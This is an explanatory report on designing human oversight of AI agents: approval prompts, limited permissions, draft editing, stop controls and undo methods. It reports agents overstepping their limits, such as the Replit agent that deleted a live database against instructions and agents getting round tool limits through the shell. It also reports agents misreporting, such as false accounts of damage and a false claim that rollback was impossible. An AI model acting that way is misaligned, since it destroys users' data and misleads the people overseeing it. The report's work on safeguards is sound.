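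They also point to industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and by their count none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This argument has weakened since Claude Code made an automated check its default.

One compromise is to let a model approve routine actions and refer the doubtful ones to a person. Yan tested this with 44 people, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the user's requests, but people approved 46% of them. A referral lets the person stop an action, but she still has to recognise that something is wrong.

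### Permissions of limited scope

Fewer approval prompts would give people more time for each one, but that isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A method that reduces the number of prompts also has to stop harmful actions or make the remaining prompts easier to judge.

A standing permission lets an agent repeat an action without asking again. Many systems offer "allow once" and "always allow", where the second option covers everything a tool can do. An owner who gets tired of approving emails with a brochure attached and chooses "always allow" could end up authorising any email, with any attachment, to anyone.

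Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers narrower choices, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient. It describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. Later actions run without a prompt if they stay within the approved limits on all four. If the agent tries to attach a file from another folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

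In a test of ConLeash, 16 people each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary permissions. They chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited form in 13.3% with ordinary permissions. Permissions they had already granted covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

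These results show that people will use limited permissions, but not that they refuse harmful requests more often. When an action crosses a limit, ConLeash can only prompt the user for approval, and a tired user may approve it. The limits also depend on a language model that sometimes misinterprets actions.

ConLeash also lets people write prohibitions that no later approval can override. In the study, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 that participants wrote. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". The shop owner could let $14 refunds to customers in the chipped-mug log go through without a prompt, and prohibit refunds to any card that wasn't used to pay for the order.

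### Rules that users write in advance

People can also reduce prompts by setting general rules before the agent starts. Yan compared this design with two others in a study of 113 people, none of whom worked in software. In one, participants approved or refused every action. In the other, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest. To set general rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

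Every participant supervised the same 18 simulated actions. Eleven were needed to fulfill the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Result | Approve every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
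| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people approved every action individually. It was about 15 points lower than with automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time compared with approving every action, although they might over a longer period, since people would write them only once.

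The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this design, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without affecting any necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

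Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more of the actions they saw. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left more permissive people to answer them and may account for part of the difference. But this wouldn't explain why the design blocked fewer unrequested actions overall.

Participants may also have welcomed some of those actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The blocking rate therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its task, not exactly how well they prevented harm. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a design protects people.

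Four categories are also too broad for some decisions. If the shop's owner chose "never" for spending money, the assistant couldn't pay the refunds she wants, but if she chose "allow", it could pay any amount. A rule that combines an amount, a reason and a recipient would let her settle more cases in advance. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after repeated approvals, for the user to confirm. The user should check these proposals carefully, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

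### Grouped approvals

A system can also ask the user to approve several steps at once. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking an agent's work consistently looked at the result, worked out what had gone wrong, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Frequent checks take up time, but a late check can mean redoing a lot of work. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time.

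In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes, tasks took 13.54% less time with checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. The test doesn't show whether people who review steps in groups catch as many errors as people who approve each step, because it compared checkpoints only with a check at the end.

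Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints come after the agent has done the work, which is fine for a draft but too late for a payment. The shop's assistant would have to hold the day's refunds and pay them only after the owner approved the list. A list could make some errors easier to see than separate prompts would. If it shows nine mug refunds for $14 and one for $40, the larger amount stands out, as does an order that appears twice.

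If the owner approves the day's ten refunds together each evening, one careless click could approve them all. The software could require separate approval for any refund that is unusually large or repeats an earlier one, so that clicking "approve all" would not release it. She would then answer two or three prompts a day instead of ten, but customers would have to wait until the evening for their money.

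## Editing what the AI has produced

An action prompt lets the shop's owner approve or refuse, but a reply with one wrong sentence needs a correction. She may be able to edit the output, the rule or setting that produced it, and what the assistant remembers.

### Outputs, rules and memory

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply saying the shop accepts returns for 14 days, when the real limit is 30. If the owner changes "14" to "30" in the draft, this customer gets the right answer, but later drafts may repeat the mistake.

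To prevent that, she has to find out where the 14 came from. It may be in the written policy the assistant reads before each reply. Correcting the policy changes every later reply about returns, but not the ones already sent, so she also needs a way to find the customers who received the wrong limit.

The number could also come from the assistant's memory, the notes that the software saves from one conversation and gives the model in later ones. Perhaps she once mentioned a 14-day limit for a Christmas sale. A saved note affects a reply only when the software retrieves it, which could be every day or once a year. If the note contradicts the policy, the model may follow either. She can correct the note only if she can see it, so the assistant needs a page that lists each note, shows where it came from and lets her change or delete it.

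Users can't always change the instructions behind an AI's output. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a Dutch hospital where 100 clinicians could start their replies to patients from an AI draft. All 14 specialties shared the same instructions to the model, and the clinicians could neither see nor change them. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%. The researchers didn't ask why the rates differed, but they recommend trying separate instructions for each specialty.

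### When one correction becomes a general rule

A longtime customer asks to return a teapot after 45 days. The AI assistant correctly drafts a polite refusal, but the shop's owner edits it to accept the return as a favour. If the assistant learns from her edits, it could infer from this edit alone that this customer may return things late, that teapots have a longer limit, or that the shop accepts any return after 45 days. If it adopts the broadest rule and ten customers a week ask about late returns, it will offer all of them an exception she meant only for this customer.

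The risk grows when several people correct the same assistant. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three expert replies to each of 40 patient messages and treated one expert's reply as a draft for another. They estimated that a colleague's reply would reduce a clinician's edits by only 24%, about the same as a draft from the best AI models (25% to 26%). The estimate comes from software that compared finished replies, not from observing clinicians edit. It still suggests that a rule learned from one employee's corrections may not suit another.

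Some of these differences are deliberate. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, worked with nine eye surgeons in India who answered common questions about cataract surgery. One said his advice on swimming depends on whether the patient uses a city pool or a rural borewell. Another thought the hospital would want every surgeon to give the same date for a check-up. Software can't determine from an edit alone which kind of difference it reflects.

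A safer design applies each edit to one reply unless the owner chooses otherwise. The software can propose a general rule, such as "Accept returns up to 45 days from customers with more than ten orders", and let her narrow it, set an end date or decline it. She should then run the new rule on last month's mail to see which replies would change. Before launch, the Dutch hospital's team similarly tested each version of its instructions on at least 20 past messages per category, and revised the instructions three to six times.

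### Errors planted in doctors' drafts

Editing prevents harm only if the editor notices what is wrong. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 practising primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these drafts misspelled a medicine, gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and attributed the symptoms of a child's dangerous diabetes complication to a stomach bug.

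At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited it but left the error in. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, although 15 considered the drafts safe to use.

More than one in five of the drafts these doctors read contained an error, so the shop's owner, who sees an error in only one draft in fifty, might catch an even smaller share of the errors. But the patients were fictional, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting.

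People sometimes correct AI text much more successfully. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a clinician who was present at a conversation can compare the text with what she remembers. The shop's owner has neither advantage when she checks a draft about an order she doesn't recall.

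### Why a draft anchors its reader

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to stay close to the first answer they see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

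People leave sentences in an AI's draft that they wouldn't have written themselves, partly because leaving them takes no effort. One surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study tells his patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left "1 week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". He considered only whether the advice was bad enough to change, not what he would have advised if he were writing from scratch.

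A draft also determines which topics the reader thinks about. She can check the sentences it contains, but nothing prompts her to notice what they leave out. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while AI models without special instructions did so in 2%. Similarly, the shop's assistant could write a fluent reply about a broken cup without asking for the photo that the owner would need to approve a refund.

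### Answering first and other remedies

If the first answer a person sees influences her so strongly, one remedy is to have her give her own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of an AI suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. One design asked participants for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only on request.

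When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% of those who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing group found the right ingredient 27% of the time, and the other group 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

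Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions before seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they revised their answers. But they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. Because every doctor answered first, the study can't show how many more would have answered wrongly if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

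Answering first seems to protect people mainly when they are confident in their answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

People edit an AI's version lightly even after writing a whole text themselves. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues and then edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. The participants changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Separate readers judged the opinions in the AI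 versions to be more extreme, and most writers said they didn't want this change. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited.

If the shop's owner wrote every reply before seeing the AI's draft, she would also lose most of the draft's benefit. She could instead choose only "refund", "replace" or "neither" before she sees the draft. That takes a few seconds, and the software can then flag a draft that contradicts her choice.

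Another remedy is to ask about assumptions. For a refund email, a suitable question would be whether the customer returned the whole order. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, without increasing mental load. Participants thought "what if" questions helped them more, and combining both kinds brought no clear benefit.

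The owner can also write the text herself and have the assistant comment on it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with AI comments pinned to exact passages of a writer's text. With pinned comments, writers changed less of the document, pasted in fewer words and felt more in control, and their revisions were of similar quality. Having the assistant only comment avoids anchoring the owner to a finished draft, but she has to write the reply.

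### Design choices for reviewing drafts

Showing changes against the original is most useful when software rewrites the text. In one part of Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors typed instructions such as "remove the third sentence", and the system marked additions in green and deletions in red. It misapplied instructions five times, once by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The colors helped doctors notice these mistakes, and they could return to the previous version.

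Marking the passages the AI is unsure of could direct the owner to a guessed delivery date. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple form of this by showing the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and found no significant difference from showing an explanation alone. Marks may also make the rest of the text look safe, although a model can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. A mark is more dependable when ordinary software can check the reason for it, for example when a date in the draft doesn't match the order record.

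Links to sources can help or mislead. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong when the AI was right adopted its answer in 77% of cases where they thought a source supported it and in 34% where they didn't. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 with it. The researchers didn't assign the support at random, so some of those wrong answers might have persuaded doctors without any links. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. For the shop, a link should therefore open the exact line of the order record.

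Offering several drafts helps if they differ in substance. One reply offering a refund and another offering a replacement would give the owner a real choice, but three replies in different tones may all promise the same wrong date. Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI had a similar problem. It suggested four ways to replace an ingredient in each meal, but when it had misidentified the main source of carbohydrates, all four replaced the wrong ingredient.

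Finally, the software can require the user to open a draft before sending it. The Dutch hospital did this and also made its clinicians choose between the draft and a blank reply. This rule prevents anyone from sending a batch of drafts unseen, but it can't make anyone read them. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation could see the faulty drafts and still sent many unchanged.

### When drafts save time

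Clinicians in the Dutch hospital took a median of 153 seconds per message when they kept a substantial part of the AI draft and 157 seconds when they started with a blank reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they kept the draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin. When they started from a draft but discarded nearly all of it, they took 171 seconds.

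An American study of more than 55,000 patient messages found a somewhat larger gain. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw, and the time they spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. Both studies ended in 2024, so better models may now save more time. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), which covered 51 messages, clinicians thought drafts from models run by their own institution needed less editing than those from the records supplier Epic.

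Sharma and colleagues' questions were shorter and closer to a shop's mail. This table applies their average times to the shop's 250 weekly replies.

| Method | Answers changed | Time per reply | Time for 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | – | 52 seconds | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| Edit the draft directly | 24% | 28 seconds | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Tell the AI what to change | 35% | 46 seconds | 3 hours 13 minutes |

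Nearly all the time saved by direct editing came from drafts the doctors left unchanged. Drafts they edited took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. Unchanged drafts took about 21 seconds, as calculated from the averages.

Let *r* be the time to read a draft, *W* the time to write a reply from scratch, and *q* the share of drafts that the owner reads and then replaces completely. Drafts take longer than writing when

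*r* + *q* × *W* > *W*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *r*/*W*.

If she takes 21 seconds to read a draft and 52 to write an answer herself, she loses time once she replaces more than about 60% of the drafts, or 150 a week. If she replaces only the five bad ones, she needs about an hour and a half. But AI drafts often include details that she would have left out and now has to check. In Sharma and colleagues' study, answers that began as AI drafts were almost four times as long as those the doctors wrote themselves. If reading and checking a draft takes 41 seconds, the limit falls to about 21%, or 53 drafts a week.

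She saves this time only if she would otherwise write the replies herself. If the assistant already sends them, reading all 250 adds about $44 of work, and catching 35% of the five bad ones prevents only $17.50 in losses.

Using drafts may improve answers as well as save time. In Sharma and colleagues' study, other doctors rated the AI-assisted answers more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. Ratings of "harmful" were rare with all three methods, but answers written from scratch received 14, compared with 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts changed by instruction.

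### What an edit rate means

If the owner reads every draft and corrects only the five bad replies, she edits 2% of the drafts. If she reads none of them, her edit rate is 0%, or 4% if she adds a personal greeting to ten messages. A low rate can therefore mean that the drafts were good or that she didn't read them. Similarly, when reviewers of AI-written code request fewer changes over time, the code may be improving or they may be reading it less carefully.

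Experience also affects how much people edit AI output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors edited AI-generated abstracts less than human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average, but that authors with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts substantially more.

The log can provide better clues about whether the owner read a draft, such as how long she spent on it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors spent long enough on unchanged drafts, on average, to read them. If the owner approves a 60-word draft in two seconds, she hasn't read it. A long pause is weaker evidence that she has, because she may have been serving a customer.

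The content of the edits also shows some of what people check. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 real patient visits and found that clinicians changed facts, such as tests ordered, symptoms and prescriptions, much more often than style. If the shop's owner regularly corrects dates and amounts, she is evidently checking at least some of them, but her corrections don't show how many wrong ones she has missed.

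## Stopping an action and undoing it

The shop's owner can edit a reply only until the assistant sends it. Once the assistant has started to act, she may need to stop it, undo what it has done, or both.

### Four controls that are easy to confuse

Suppose the assistant is paying the 12 chipped-mug refunds, and the owner notices that the fifth customer received $40 instead of $14. She looks for a "Cancel" button, which could do any of four things depending on the software.

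| Control | What it does | Example from the shop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Prevents further steps | Refunds 6 to 12 don't go out | The five refunds already paid |
| Cancel | Withdraws an action that is waiting to run | The owner removes a refund scheduled for this evening | Everything that has already run |
| Restore | Returns the affected thing to its earlier state | An archived message goes back to the inbox | Whatever people did in the meantime |
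| Compensate | Makes up for a lasting effect with a new action | The owner asks the customer to return the extra $26 | The original effect, plus the trouble of making up for it |

If she stops the assistant and assumes this also reversed the fifth refund, nobody will ask the customer for the $26 back. She may also press the button just as the sixth refund is being sent to the payment service. After a stop, the software should list the steps that finished, the steps it prevented, and any whose outcome is unknown, so she can look those up in the payment log.

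Stopping the assistant can also leave a job half done. If it pays all the refunds before it sends any emails, stopping it between the two steps leaves customers with money they can't explain. It is safer to pay and email one customer at a time, and to stop between customers unless the owner asks for an immediate halt.

A stop button has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the paper behind *YoloFS*, a file system for AI agents, examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of the reports, an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the software shortened a long session. A stop button should therefore cut off the assistant's access to the mailbox and the payment account, rather than send it a message asking it to stop.

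### Pausing and taking over

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, browses the web for its user and shows the browser beside the agent's account of its work. The user can pause the agent at any point, or take control immediately by acting in the browser herself. If she takes control, the software reminds her to tell the agent about any changes. She might choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, then send a message to let the agent carry on.

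The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI took over when the agent was slow or wrong, and some wanted to type in sensitive information themselves. Four asked to be able to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there, especially after errors that happened while they weren't watching. The prototype lacked this feature. When they returned to a task, two also found it hard to work out what the agent had done.

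People differ in how they share control with an agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt. One group rarely stepped in. Another stepped in late and usually finished the job without the agent. A third intervened often and took turns with it, and a fourth made short, early corrections and then handed control back. Participants intervened to fix errors, to deal with pages the agent couldn't operate, and to add preferences they hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they might not be able to reverse.

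Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models learned from moments when people intervened, so they had little chance to learn about mistakes nobody noticed.

### How closely people watch

Someone has to be watching an agent to stop it in time. Several Magentic-UI participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A quarter of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues felt that their attention to agents was limited or had declined.

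Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, based on usage records, that people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

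Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to stepping in when something needs attention. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which people interrupt more often. Users don't always interrupt because of a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help.

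People are much better at reacting to visible errors than at finding hidden ones. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed visibly, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and were still confident. The shop's owner would probably press "Stop" if the payment service showed an error, but not if it paid the wrong amount without showing one.

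The longer a user takes to notice a fault and stop the assistant, the more damage the fault can do. If the assistant acts every ten seconds and she checks it every five minutes, it takes 30 actions between checks. A fault that begins at a random moment will affect about 15 actions on average before she looks, and more if she doesn't recognise it immediately. A stop button protects her better if the assistant works slowly or delays risky actions.

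### Five ways to undo

The simplest way to undo a series of actions is to run their inverses in reverse order. The software records each action the assistant takes and looks up its inverse. Suppose the assistant raises a $20 price by 10% and then adds $1 for packaging, which makes $23. Subtracting $1 and then dividing by 1.1 restores the price to $20, but dividing first gives $19.91. The obvious inverse can also be wrong, since lowering $22 by 10% gives $19.80 instead of $20.

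Reversing an action may leave something behind even when the reversal looks correct. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it. If the table had numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table that hadn't been there before. The leftover table is probably harmless, but software that is supposed to restore the earlier state exactly has to check for it.

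If the software saves a snapshot before an action, it can restore that copy instead of working out how to reverse the action, but it recovers only what the copy contains. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records successive versions of a project, but Git skips files the user has told it to ignore, and these often hold passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. The user should therefore store snapshots where the agent can't reach them.

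Staging leaves the original alone until a person accepts the change. The assistant edits a separate copy of the price list, and the owner compares the two versions before accepting or discarding the new one. Discarding it is easy because the live list never changed. Accepting it could overwrite a colleague's work if the colleague has edited the live list since the copy was made, so the software should check for such edits first.

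For messages, the equivalent is a delay before sending. The "undo send" button in email programs such as Gmail removes a message from a queue before it goes out, rather than recalling it from the recipient. If the owner checks the queue every *T* minutes and each message waits *D* minutes, her chance of seeing a given message before it goes out is *D*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. If she checks every 25 minutes, a five-minute delay gives her a one-in-five chance of seeing the message, and she still has to spot the error. A 25-minute delay would let her see every reply once, but replies would go out later.

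Compensation handles jobs that consist of several lasting steps. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out the standard method in a 1987 paper on databases called *Sagas*. They split a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gave each step a compensating action *C*. Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the steps it has completed, starting with the latest:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

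Suppose a customer orders the shop's last teapot. The assistant charges her card, reserves the teapot and tries to book a courier, but the booking fails. It then releases the teapot and refunds the card. These steps don't undo everything. The customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, and another customer may have seen "sold out" and bought a teapot elsewhere.

A compensating action, such as a refund, can fail too, so the software must be able to retry it safely. If a refund times out, a second attempt shouldn't pay the customer twice. The usual solution is to give each refund a unique label so that the payment service ignores a repeat. Steps that can't be compensated for should come last. For example, an assistant should send the confirmation email only after it has booked the courier.

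### When a colleague has edited the same list

Undoing a mistake becomes harder when other people keep working after it. At ten o'clock, the assistant updates the shop's price list and accidentally changes the teapot's price from $32 to $23. At eleven, a colleague raises the bowl's price from $18 to $20 because the supplier charges more. At noon, the owner notices the teapot's price. She can choose among three kinds of restore.

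| Item | Before the assistant | After the assistant | At noon | Full restore | Conditional restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | $32 | $23 | $23 | $32 | $23 | $32 |
| Bowl | $18 | $18 | $20 | $18 | $20 | $20 |

A full restore returns the whole list to how it was before ten o'clock, which corrects the teapot but also erases the colleague's work without warning. A conditional restore first checks whether the list is still exactly as the assistant left it. Because the bowl has changed since then, it restores nothing and leaves the decision to a person.

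A three-way merge compares three versions of each line: the one before the assistant's change (*b*), the one after it (*a*) and the current one (*c*). If *c* = *a*, nobody has changed the line since the assistant did, so the software restores *b*. If *b* = *a*, the assistant never changed the line, so the software keeps *c*. If all three differ, both the assistant and somebody else have changed the line, and a person has to choose.

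Waghmare and Sufi tested these three methods on four small text files. With no later edits, all three restored every file. When someone had later edited a different paragraph, the full restore erased that edit in all four files, the conditional restore changed nothing, and the merge removed only the agent's change. When the later edit was on the same line, the full restore also erased it, while the other two methods left the conflict for a person to resolve. The files were artificial and the edits came one after another, so the experiment shows how the methods behave but not how often they would succeed in a busy office.

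A merge can also produce a list with inconsistent prices. Suppose the colleague had added a set of one teapot and one bowl for $43, the sum of the prices she saw. The merge would return the teapot to $32 and leave the set at $43, although the two items now cost $52 separately. This happens because the merge compares lines and has no record that one price depended on another.

Databases can apply the same check to a single entry. The reverse command would be "set the teapot's price to $32 if it is still $23". In the SQLite experiments, a conditional command like this corrected the entry and kept later changes to other rows. If someone had changed the same row, the command matched nothing and left the newer value in place. The database's own rollback command could not undo the agent's changes, because it cancels only changes that are not yet final, and the agent's tool had finalised them at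 once.

In the Git experiments, undo reversed the wrong change. An agent saved a version, a contributor then saved another, and the researchers ran the documented undo, which steps back by one version. This removed the contributor's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. An "undo last change" button in the shop could likewise reverse the colleague's edit. The button should show which change it will reverse, who made it and when.

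When a merge was already in progress, Git's undo restored the files and the history but also lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi had classed this action as exactly restorable, and they found the exception only by trying the undo. They also tested web forms, where reopening a closed tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they used, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. The owner should therefore test an undo on the programs she uses before she relies on it.

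### What 290 reports of file damage show

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are from GitHub, where programmers report faults, and the rest are from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They cover 13 products, with the most reports about Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

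They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The table covers the first two groups. Each row leaves out reports in which the answer was unknown, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
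| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

The last two figures add up to the 40% of cases in which some or all of the loss was permanent. That isn't the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent, because people are more likely to publish a disaster than a slip they fixed in a minute. The 83% who noticed immediately may also be too high, because nobody reports damage they haven't found.

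Many of the errors were small misunderstandings with large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for a user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Others deleted files they had been asked to archive or rename. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the agent's project, so backing up only the project wouldn't have been enough.

Restrictions often failed because they applied to specific commands rather than their effects. In 77 reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools didn't cover the shell, where it could type commands directly. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the approved tool could delete it through the shell. Strict limits also caused problems. One user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

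In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He reported that, although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

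The owner shouldn't rely on the assistant to tell her whether she can recover something. She needs written instructions for restoring the mailbox and the price list, and a way to follow them without the assistant's help.

Anthropic narrowly avoided a larger loss, which it described in August 2026. An agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's automated check flagged the commands before they ran. When a command could discard unsaved work in Git, the check now also receives a list of that work so it can consider the possible loss.

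### A file system that stages an agent's changes

YoloFS combines staging with snapshots. It sits between the agent and the computer's files and works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. Any file that the command creates or changes goes into a separate store, and the original stays as it was.
2. YoloFS keeps a map of the changes. For each file name, the agent gets the changed copy, the original, or nothing if it has deleted the file. It can continue as though its changes were real.
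3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Undoing work doesn't erase it, so the agent can return to it if undoing it was a mistake. Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads protected files. Its rules apply to the file, whichever command the agent uses to reach it.

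To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 ordinary-looking commands that did hidden damage, such as a code checker that also deleted source files. They gave these to Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, without telling it to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it recognised and reversed the damage in eight. In the code-checking task, it saw that two files were missing, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and undid the deletion.

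In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One command copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. Another overwrote the user's settings during an installation. YoloFS still held these changes for review, so the originals were safe, but no person took part in the experiment. A user who accepted every change without reading it would have made the damage permanent. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is harder to notice in a larger project.

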